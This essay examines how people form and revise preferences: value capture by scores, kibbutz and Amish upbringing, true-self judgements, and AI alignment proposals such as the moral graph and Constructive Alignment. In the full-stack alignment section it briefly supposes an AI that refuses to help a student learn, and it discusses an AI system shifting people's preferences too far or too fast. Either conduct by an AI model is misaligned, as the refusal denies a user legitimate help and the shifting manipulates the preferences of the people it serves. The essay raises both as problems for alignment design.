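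Ruth could use the app without value capture. She could follow its targets for a few months, ask whether she was playing better and enjoying it more, and drop them if she wasn't. Nguyen has no objection to this. But she might also be captured while still sincerely saying that she plays for the love of music, if she judged each week by the minutes. Nguyen calls this application capture and suspects that it is just as common as the more obvious kind.

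In the last step, Ruth loses values fitted to her own life. Nguyen illustrates this with his own rock climbing. At first he tried to move up the standard scale of difficulty, as new climbers usually do, and it made him miserable. Then he looked for elegant climbs and tried to do them as delicately as he could, and he began to come home happy. He could change his aim because he noticed how climbing felt. A climber who goes only by the official scale can't alter it, just as Ruth can't alter how her app counts.

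He thinks better metrics wouldn't solve the problem, because large institutions need measures that strangers can apply the same way everywhere. He borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter, the hide, which was once used in England to mean enough land to support a family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so only local people could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, which makes it more useful to a distant official but less useful to someone who wants to know whether a farm will feed her children.

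Value capture differs from Goodhart's law, which is about measures that stop tracking a goal. People who notice that a measure has gone wrong can go back to the goal, but they may no longer have that goal if their values have been captured.

Nguyen's main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the *US News & World Report* rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, students had to decide whether they wanted, say, a school that trained corporate lawyers or one that served poor communities nearby. In the online discussions that Espeland and Sauder read, most applicants seemed to assume they should go to the highest-ranked school that would admit them. But employers look at the rankings too, so applicants could follow them for purely practical reasons. The United Nations' ranking of countries by quality of life is better evidence, because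 no money or penalty depended on it. Its compilers warned that it was a gross simplification, but according to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, governments still became very eager to move up.

Experiments also provide some support. In experiments published in 2016, Jordan Etkin found that when people measured an activity such as walking, they did more of it but enjoyed it less. They were also less inclined to continue once the measuring stopped. We would expect this if the number had partly replaced whatever they liked about walking.

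Nguyen concedes that scores have benefits. People often buy step counters to motivate themselves to walk more, and a 2022 review of earlier reviews found that people with activity trackers walked about 1,800 more steps a day. Scores also save people from having to work out what they value and explain it to others. And when millions of people have to act together to cut carbon emissions or raise vaccination rates, they need a target that everyone can understand. He therefore recommends what he calls value federalism, in which people share some values on a large scale and settle others in small groups or alone. A common target for emissions may be worth its drawbacks, but he sees little to gain from everyone having the same idea of fitness or good music.

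C. Thi Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) is about why scores are enjoyable in games but can be deadening at work. Players adopt a game's goal for an evening and then drop it. They can also switch games or change the rules, whereas few people can set aside their grades or citation counts.

Critics have attacked the idea that getting values from outside is wrong. Everybody gets values from parents, friends and teachers, as feminist philosophers have stressed in arguing that people become autonomous through their relationships. Nguyen says their objections refuted an earlier version of his argument, which treated value capture as a violation of autonomy. He now bases his argument on the poor fit between a standard value and a particular life. John Owens and Alan Cribb think fitness trackers may help people deliberate about their health. The bigger problem, they think, is that no device can give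 a poor person more time or a safer street to walk in. Nguyen thinks the devices harm the deliberation as well.

A further objection is that judgement without numbers can be worse. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argued in *Noise* (2021) that professionals who rely on their own judgement often reach very different decisions about the same case, and that simple scoring rules can be fairer. This is a strong argument for using scores to choose between applicants, but a weaker one for wanting a high score for its own sake, which is what worries Nguyen. Nguyen also assumes that people notice whether a value suits them and adjust it if it doesn't. Many people don't notice, and for someone who would otherwise have spent the evening on the sofa, a ready-made value may be better than the one she had.

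### The kibbutz

Some communities have set out to shape their members' wants. Young Jewish immigrants founded the first kibbutz, Degania, near the Sea of Galilee in 1910, and about 270 more eventually followed. Members owned property in common, ate together, and received the same share whatever work they did. In most kibbutzim, children slept in a children's house from infancy and spent only a few hours a day with their parents. The founders hoped that children raised this way would become cooperative adults with little interest in private property.

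In 2006, Bradley Ruffle and Richard Sosis published a test of whether kibbutz members were more cooperative than city people. Two anonymous players each decided how much to take from a shared 100 shekels. Whatever they left grew by half, and they split it. Kibbutz members left more than city people did when paired with another kibbutz member, but no more when paired with someone from a city. So their stronger preference for cooperating applied only to other kibbutz members. Ruffle and Sosis concluded that most of the difference came from who chose to live on a kibbutz rather than from upbringing.

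Raising kibbutz children in groups may have had an unplanned effect on whom they found attractive. In 1971, Joseph Shepher reported that among nearly 2,800 marriages of people who had grown up on kibbutzim, he found none between two people who had spent their first six years together in the same children's group. He thought that early closeness had prevented attraction. But when Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 people from such groups for a 2009 article, many remembered being attracted to someone in their group. The lack of marriages therefore does not show that attraction was always absent.

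Members gave up the children's houses first. Parents, especially mothers, wanted their children at home at night, and some kibbutzim allowed this before 1970. By the late 1990s, children no longer slept in the children's houses. Equal pay lasted longer, but many kibbutzim fell heavily into debt in the 1980s, and from the late 1990s most began to pay members according to their work. The economist Ran Abramitzky traced individuals between the 1983 and 1995 censuses and found that more educated and skilled members were more likely to leave. He also found that richer kibbutzim were more likely to keep equal sharing, which makes sense if members would accept equality as long as it didn't cost them too much.

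The change in pay seems to have changed people's views in turn. Abramitzky and colleagues reported in 2022 that after a kibbutz introduced unequal wages, its members voted less for the left and came to favour markets more. Their approval of the new system is therefore only weak evidence that it was better, and the same is true of their parents' approval of the old one.

Most of these kibbutzim still guarantee a minimum income to members who earn little, and a few dozen still share equally. Members most completely abandoned the part of the system that reached furthest into family life.

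### The Amish

The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, live in church districts of a few dozen families. The adults of each district agree on a set of rules, the Ordnung, and review them twice a year before communion. When a new device appears, they ask how it would affect their life together. Most districts of the Old Order, the largest branch, let members hire a driver but forbid them to own a car, because owning one would make it easy to live and shop far from the neighbours. Early in the twentieth century, many districts decided against telephones in the home, partly because people would ring each other instead of visiting. Many later allowed several families to share a telephone in a hut by the road.

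Like Ruth's drawer, the hut makes a temptation a little less convenient. But the whole district adopts it together, so it also addresses the collective trap that kept students on TikTok.

In *The Amish* (2013), Donald Kraybill, Karen Johnson-Weiner and Steven Nolt estimated that about 85% of Amish children join the church as adults. They have to ask for baptism, usually at around 20 and often after a few years of relative freedom. Most of them left school at about 14, and nearly everyone they love is Amish, so the 85% figure may overstate how many would choose Amish life if leaving were easier. In the large settlement around Holmes County, Ohio, stricter branches have kept more of their children than more permissive ones. This may be because strict rules deepen young people's attachment to Amish life, or because they leave them less prepared to live outside it.

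Those who join will also look contented even if growing up Amish has changed nobody's wants. Suppose we score 100 children on how much they would like a simple life, and their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with an average of 50. If the 15 with the lowest scores leave, the average among the rest is 57.5. A visitor who interviewed the remaining adults would find them happier with simplicity than most people, and might attribute this to their upbringing. She would have to interview the 15 who left as well to avoid this mistake.

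The kibbutz has the same problem, except that people also left for higher pay. The members who remained could have been those who cared most about equality or those who gained most from it.

### When a way of life counts as evidence

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society should allow "different experiments of living", because people can find out the worth of a way of life only by trying it. But if people come to like whatever life they lead, every community will report success, and these reports won't show which ways of life are better.

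The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1991 that Mill's own life shows how such an experiment can fail. His father brought him up on the ideas of Jeremy Bentham, training him to take his pleasure in the general good. At 20, Mill realised that he wouldn't be happy even if all the reforms he wanted came about at once. He fell into a long depression, and recovered partly by reading Wordsworth. Anderson thinks this counted against Bentham's view of a good life because Mill had lived by that view with great success, yet found his life empty, and the view couldn't explain why. Mill's later view, that people need to cultivate their feelings as well as their powers of analysis, explained both the depression and the recovery.

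A sceptic could reply that young men often get depressed and then recover, and that Mill was bound to approve of poetry once he loved it. Mill's case alone can't answer this objection. But Anderson's account requires more than later approval, which even a brainwashed person might give. The new view must also explain what went wrong under the old one.

Philip Kitcher, another philosopher who draws on Mill, applies the idea to whole societies. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he describes ethics as a series of experiments that human groups have carried out over tens of thousands of years, starting with rules to prevent the trouble that arises when people ignore each other's wants. A group's rules can spread because it conquers its neighbours, or because children copy the majority, as they did in Bowles's village, so Kitcher doesn't assume that the rules that won out were better. He would judge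 a change by whether it deals better with the problem the rules were for, and whether everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion where nobody relied on false beliefs and all of them cared about one another's wishes. Nobody can hold that discussion, so this test raises some of the same doubts as the fully informed adviser, though it does at least require us to consult the people for whom the experiment went badly.

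These ideas suggest that a community's experience is stronger evidence when it goes against what the community trained people to want. If people who grew up Amish say they like being Amish, their upbringing could explain that, whether or not it is a good way to live. The end of the children's houses is harder to explain by upbringing, because the founders predicted that parents would be content with them, and many of the parents who rejected them had grown up in them. Parents began rejecting them well before the debt crisis, so they weren't just responding to a lack of money. The end of equal pay is weaker evidence against equality, because the debts and the loss of skilled members came at the same time.

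Approval from inside a community can still be evidence in its favor if members knew about other ways of life and could have left without losing everyone they knew. The best judges are probably people who have tried both, such as grown children who left a kibbutz for the city and later came back. Even their judgment may depend on which life shaped them first. Ruth has so far met only people who still play in the orchestra, and she would learn more if she also talked to a few who quit.

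## Asking people which preferences they endorse, and building institutions on the answers

Ruth could learn a lot from people who quit the orchestra, but people who design apps, rules and institutions often have to decide before anyone has tried the alternatives. These designers could ask people which preferences they would like to have, and build on the answers. But people may name what they think is respectable to want, which isn't always what would be better for them.

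### What people want to want

Ruth wishes she were the sort of person who practised, and most people have similar wishes about themselves. Hudson and Roberts (2014), in *Goals to change personality traits*, developed a questionnaire about such wishes and found that the vast majority of people wanted to change. According to figures quoted by Good Medicine (2015), a health blog, more than 87% wanted to be more extraverted and more than 97% wanted to be more conscientious. In diary studies, people who wanted more of a trait tended to show less of it from day to day.

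People sometimes develop the traits they said they wanted. Hudson and Fraley followed people for 16 weeks in two experiments, reported in *Volitional personality trait change* (2015). Those who had said they wanted more of a trait tended to report gaining it, along with more of the behaviour that goes with it.

Much of the early evidence came from students, but in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, Gander and Wagner (2023) asked 2,792 German-speaking and 6,787 English-speaking adults about 24 strengths of character, such as kindness, creativity and perseverance. On average, people wanted more of all 24. About a third of the German speakers went on to a training programme built around the strengths they most wanted to develop, so their answers helped determine their training. People wanted a strength more if it tended to go with well-being, but its moral value made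 no difference, which suggests they cared more about being happier than about being morally better.

If a person wants more of all 24 strengths, we still don't know what they would give up for any of them. Ruth might tick both perseverance and kindness, but she still has to choose between practising and visiting a friend who is ill. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Gander and Wagner cite research from many countries in which an average of 60% of young adults currently wanted to change their personality, far fewer than the 97% who wanted to be more conscientious.

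### Whose values the true self has

When a person has conflicting wants, other people often decide that one of those wants is really the person's own. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested how they decide. Participants read about someone very different from themselves whose behaviour had changed, for instance as a father, and said whether the new behaviour came from his true self. They were more likely to say it did if he had changed for the better.

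Which changes counted as better depended on the observer's politics. Liberals saw more of the true self in changes towards liberal views, and conservatives in changes towards conservative ones. A third experiment tested whether people simply take feelings, rather than beliefs, to be the true self. Some participants read about a Christian man who believed homosexuality was wrong but was attracted to men. Others read about a man who believed homosexuality was acceptable but had negative feelings about it. Participants tended to choose whichever part they agreed with as the true self, so liberals and conservatives disagreed about each man.

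Lee and Feldman repeated those experiments with 803 Americans in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, and the first two results held up. In the original study, whether a change was good or bad explained about 39% of the variation in people's choices between a true and a surface self, after setting aside other factors. In the replication it explained 20%. The political effect grew from 4% to 35%, though Lee and Feldman had changed the scale and the political categories. They also found that people saw slightly more of the true self in behaviour they thought society approved of.

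Judgements about self-control follow the same pattern. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reviews findings that people's views about what someone values and whether he has shown weakness of will depend on whether they approve of what he does. Ruth's mother, who thinks television vulgar, might say that the real Ruth wants to play the viola and that watching the videos is a weakness. A friend who finds orchestras snobbish might say that the real Ruth enjoys the videos and that her wish to play the viola comes from her mother.

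This weakens any argument for overriding people's choices because they would "really" endorse something else. A planner who makes that argument may be sincere and still be describing his own values. The experiments cast less doubt on Ruth's account of herself, because participants were judging strangers. But people tend to see their own true selves as good too, so she may disown the wants she is least proud of. To learn more than that, a designer has to ask her about something more specific than her ideals.

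### Designing for values

Joe Edelman, an American designer, has worked on this problem since he helped develop measures of success for CouchSurfing, a website through which travellers stayed with strangers for free. Most websites treat the time people spend on them as a success. CouchSurfing instead estimated how many good hours guests and hosts spent together, and subtracted the time they spent on the site.

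Suppose a host and a guest each spend two hours searching and writing messages, then enjoy ten hours together. CouchSurfing's measure would count 20 good hours between them, minus the 4 spent on the site, for a total of 16. A measure of engagement would count only the 4, and the company could raise it by making hosts harder to find. CouchSurfing's measure could also have bad effects, such as favouring long visits over memorable ones, but pursuing it gave the company a reason to waste less of people's time.

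Edelman also distinguishes values from goals. If Ruth's goal is to practise for 30 minutes a day, an app can count the minutes. If she values listening closely to other players, a designer has to ask what makes that easier, which might be a smaller room or a rule against phones on music stands.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that matter to them for more than practical reasons. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend will check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion reflects a value, because the intimacy is part of what she cares about. The paper describes a value by listing what a person pays attention to when she chooses by it. For example, two people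 may both say they value honesty, but one watches for phrases that could mislead, while the other checks whether her words match what she feels.

### How the moral graph works

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted a way to combine many people's values into guidance for AI systems. The result, which they call a moral graph, is a map of values with arrows pointing from each value to any that people judge wiser in a given situation.

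They tried it on 500 Americans who matched the country's population by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

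A chatbot running on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 asked participants what a good answer should take into account. If someone replied with a slogan, it asked about a choice they had made or a person they admired, and what they or that person had paid attention to. One participant began by saying that abortion was murder. Later she recalled that she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was in college and more concerned about herself. She said she had since matured in her faith and changed her mind. The chatbot steered her towards what she noticed at such times of reflection, and turned the interview into a short card describing a value. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

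The software then looked for an existing card that described the same value. If it found one, it showed the participant that card and asked how well it fitted. This left 85 distinct values.

Participants then judged which values were wiser than others. A person counts one value as wiser than another in a given situation if, once she has learned to choose by it, she no longer needs the old one there. The new value might clarify what was important in the old one, or balance it against something else that matters. For example, a parent might start by demanding obedience and later realise that what she cared about was her son learning to manage himself. GPT-4 wrote stories about imaginary people making such changes, and each participant read three and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the graph gained an arrow between the two values. The final graph had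 100 arrows.

To find the wisest values, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. It gives more weight to an arrow from a value that is itself highly ranked. Suppose people judge value Y wiser than each of three others, and judge Z wiser than Y. Y has three arrows pointing to it and Z has one, so Y would win a simple count. In a standard version of PageRank, each value starts with a score of 1 and passes 85% of its total along its arrow:

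Y = 1 + 3 × 0.85 = 3.55

Z = 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 ≈ 4.02

Z wins because it improves on the value which itself improved on the others. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone to recommend the best person they know and then following the recommendations, instead of holding a vote.

They hoped this would bring out expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The result is promising, but it comes from a single question, and only 22% of the 60 relevant interviews produced that value.

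About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. They rated it higher than two similar groups rated a method in which people write statements and vote on them. The graph contained only one small cycle, although the questions were meant to be divisive.

The most striking figure, 89%, is harder to interpret because Klingefjord and colleagues describe it in two ways. They report it as the share of people who thought their own value had ended up in a fair position on the graph, but in an appendix they describe it as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. These are different claims, since Ruth might think the orchestra's vote on next season's music was fair without agreeing that Brahms was the better choice.

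### Whether "wiser" means better

The trial shows that people who start from opposed positions can agree that certain changes are improvements. They might agree because the changes are real improvements, or because of opinions they already share.

One reason for doubt is that Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write each story so that the change would seem like a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. They could check this by having the model write equally good stories about the opposite changes, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck reversed their rules for choosing between gambles. If people approved of both a move from obedience to independence and the reverse, the arrows would mostly reflect how GPT-4 told the stories.

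The true-self research gives another reason. If people take whatever they approve of in a stranger to be that stranger's real self, they may also take it to be wise. A sample of Americans in 1800 could have followed the same procedure and drawn an arrow towards accepting one's station in life.

The number of judgements is also small. Five hundred people reading three stories each gives at most 1,500 judgements, so each of the 100 arrows rests on at most 15 judgements on average. PageRank then combines arrows into chains, which assumes that if B is wiser than A and C wiser than B, then C is wiser than A. Klingefjord and colleagues found some support for this assumption over one extra step. It may fail over longer chains, such as Ruth's path from joining the orchestra to wanting to give up her job.

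Still, the definition of "wiser" requires more than approval: the new value has to keep what mattered in the old one or explain what the old one missed, as Mill's later view explained why his earlier one had left him empty. The definition also needs no final theory of the good, because it compares only two values in one situation. A sample of people can get such a comparison wrong, but others can examine the reasons they give. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest replacing the invented stories with accounts of real changes people have been through. That would help, particularly if the accounts included some from people who had changed and later gone back.

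### Two plans for using the answers

Even a good map of values is useless if institutions ignore it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how institutions can lose track of what a person wants. She wants meaningful connection, but the software she uses records engagement, the company that runs it reports daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each party may do its job well by its own measure, but none of them measures whether she finds connection, so making the software better at serving the company wouldn't help.

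Edelman and colleagues blame the way software and institutions represent what people want. A list of preferences can show that someone puts her career before her friends, but not whether she is ambitious or under pressure. Plain text is only a little better. An AI system told to be helpful might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, or refuse to help her learn, and either response would fit the instruction. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which also record what a value is for, how it relates to other values and what would count as an improvement on it. They compare this to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences but not what they say.

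One of Edelman and colleagues' five proposals is an intermediary that would bargain with companies on behalf of thousands of customers. For example, it would pay a gym for its members' lasting vitality instead of for memberships, which would give the gym a reason to care whether people came back. But the intermediary would have to measure vitality in a way that both sides accepted, and Nguyen's worries about value capture would apply to that measure. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation as an open question, and describe work on thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

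Kanwal and Tran concentrate on what an AI system may do to a person's preferences over time. They propose Constructive Alignment, in which the system tries to improve a person's well-being within five constraints. It should not set her immediate wants, goals and deeper values against each other. She should endorse the outcome when she looks back. The system should not shift her preferences too far or too fast, and should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

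Constraints such as the limit on influence leave much undecided. Suppose Ruth's taste for videos would stay at 4 out of 10 without a new app, but rises to 5, 6 and 7 in her first three months of using it. The monthly gaps are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, so a limit of 5 on the total would forbid the app. But a program that taught her to love the viola at the same rate would break the same limit. Kanwal and Tran reply that the right comparison varies, and that an educational program might have to be compared with a human tutor instead of with no program, but someone then has to decide which programs are educational.

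The constraints rule out more together than separately. Arneson's pill would pass the test of looking back, since the man who took it would be delighted with his television, but it would violate the limit on influence. Micah Carroll and co-authors considered a stricter rule, which would allow only policies that are at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences in the model. Doing nothing always passes that test, so the rule might rarely recommend anything else.

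Kanwal and Tran haven't tested their framework, and they don't say how large the limits are. They cite their own earlier finding that students' preferences about education can rest on mistaken folk theories, and change when someone corrects the mistakes. They also concede that the constraints can't settle which changes count as improvements. Of these proposals, only the moral graph has had a trial. That trial tested how to collect and rank values, not whether people who lived with an AI system or institution built on the results came to want better things.

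### An inner self that may not exist

The economist Robert Sugden objects to the search for people's real preferences. In a 2016 paper with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he criticised economists who treat a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, planners can remove the errors the shell causes and serve the preferences of the agent inside.

Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter, and a planner wants to know his underlying preference. Sugden imagines a version of the man with perfect attention, memory and self-control, and sees no reason why this version's desire for cake shouldn't still depend on where it is placed. The man hasn't made a mistake in reasoning, so the planner can remove every error and still not find a preference to serve.

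Sugden's *The Community of Advantage* (2018) judges institutions by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they turn out to want, whether or not their wants are consistent. On this view, Ruth should have access to both an orchestra and videos, and nobody needs to work out which she would choose if she were perfectly rational. Sugden also doubts that people who break their resolutions generally want someone to stop them.

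This is a strong objection to planners who claim to know Ruth's hidden ranking. It is weaker against the moral graph, which is built by asking people to compare values and can leave a conflict unresolved. A second-order preference also doesn't have to come from an inner rational self. The phone users who gave up money to keep their time limits wanted those limits, and a tool that offers them is an opportunity Sugden would welcome. He would object to imposing the limits on people who hadn't asked for them.

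His standard is less helpful when the supplier also shapes what people want. If a year of using a feed trains Ruth to want more of it, and the feed then provides more, she has all the opportunities she now wants. To object, she needs some view of how her wants should form.

### Who runs the interview

In *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), the legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger worry that well-meaning designers will shape people into behaving like simple machines. People disagree about what makes a life good, so no designer has the authority to engineer everyone towards one answer. Frischmann and Selinger would protect basic capacities that people need under almost any answer, such as thinking for themselves and forming relationships. They also want some of people's surroundings to stay unplanned, with room to be "off".

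Edelman and colleagues share the aim, and say that their approach doesn't impose a single vision of flourishing. But the form of a question can favour some answers. The woman who began by calling abortion murder was making a claim about what abortion is, but the chatbot asked what she paid attention to. The winning value in her part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth". An adviser following it would consider the girl's own relationship with her faith and conscience. Someone who thinks a child's life is at stake may feel that the procedure was biased against her view from the start, because it focused on the girl's conscience.

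Whoever runs the procedure also chooses the questions, the sample, the model that writes the cards and the rule for combining the answers. Edelman and colleagues warn that when a person and an AI system work out a statement together, it is hard to tell which parts the person would have said on her own and which she merely accepted from the system. This warning applies to the moral graph. About 95% of participants said that the merged card represented them well, but people whose valuation of wine can be swayed by digits from their social security number may also accept a flattering description of their values. Organisers of deliberative polls have similar power over the briefings, though participants can argue back.

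One response is to have rival teams run the procedure. If a church, a trade union and a technology company each designed an interview and got similar graphs from similar people, there would be less reason to think the result depended on who was asking. If the graphs differed, readers would learn which parts to distrust. This would cost less than most social research, since the median participant in the moral graph trial needed 15 minutes.

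### Leaving, competing and revising

Institutions can also limit the harm from a bad answer by letting people leave. In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined a society in which people could found any kind of community they liked and move between them. No planner would need to know which way of life was best, and a community that misread what its members wanted would lose them. Designers could let platforms compete in the same way, with each platform's feed built to encourage different things.

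The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin pointed out that the people with the most reason to leave a group are often the least able to. A young woman with little schooling and no friends outside her community may find her right to leave of little use. Leaving an app is easier, but it can still be hard, as it was for the students who stayed on TikTok only because everyone else did. For the option of leaving to protect people, institutions have to make leaving easier, for instance by letting users take their contacts and messages to a rival app.

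Competition also rewards whatever attracts people, which may not be what they endorse. Ruth ended up spending her evenings on her phone in a competitive market. An orchestra that promised people like her that they would be better people by Christmas might attract more members than one that honestly described its draughty hall.

Designers can also protect people's ability to change their minds without knowing what those people should prefer. A feed built on Ruth's stated values could prompt her to restate them every few months, starting from a blank page so that she doesn't just approve her old answers. It could keep a record of what she said before the feed influenced her, and let her restore her old settings and the list of accounts she followed then. The orchestra could make membership lapse each summer unless players renewed it.

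A design that respects people's capacity to revise their preferences does favour those who like to keep their options open. Some of the things people value most, such as marriage or a religious vow, depend partly on not reconsidering them every few months. A string quartet whose members might all leave each summer would probably never learn the late Beethoven quartets. Ruth could reasonably choose to commit herself to a quartet for five years, and the design would have to allow that too.
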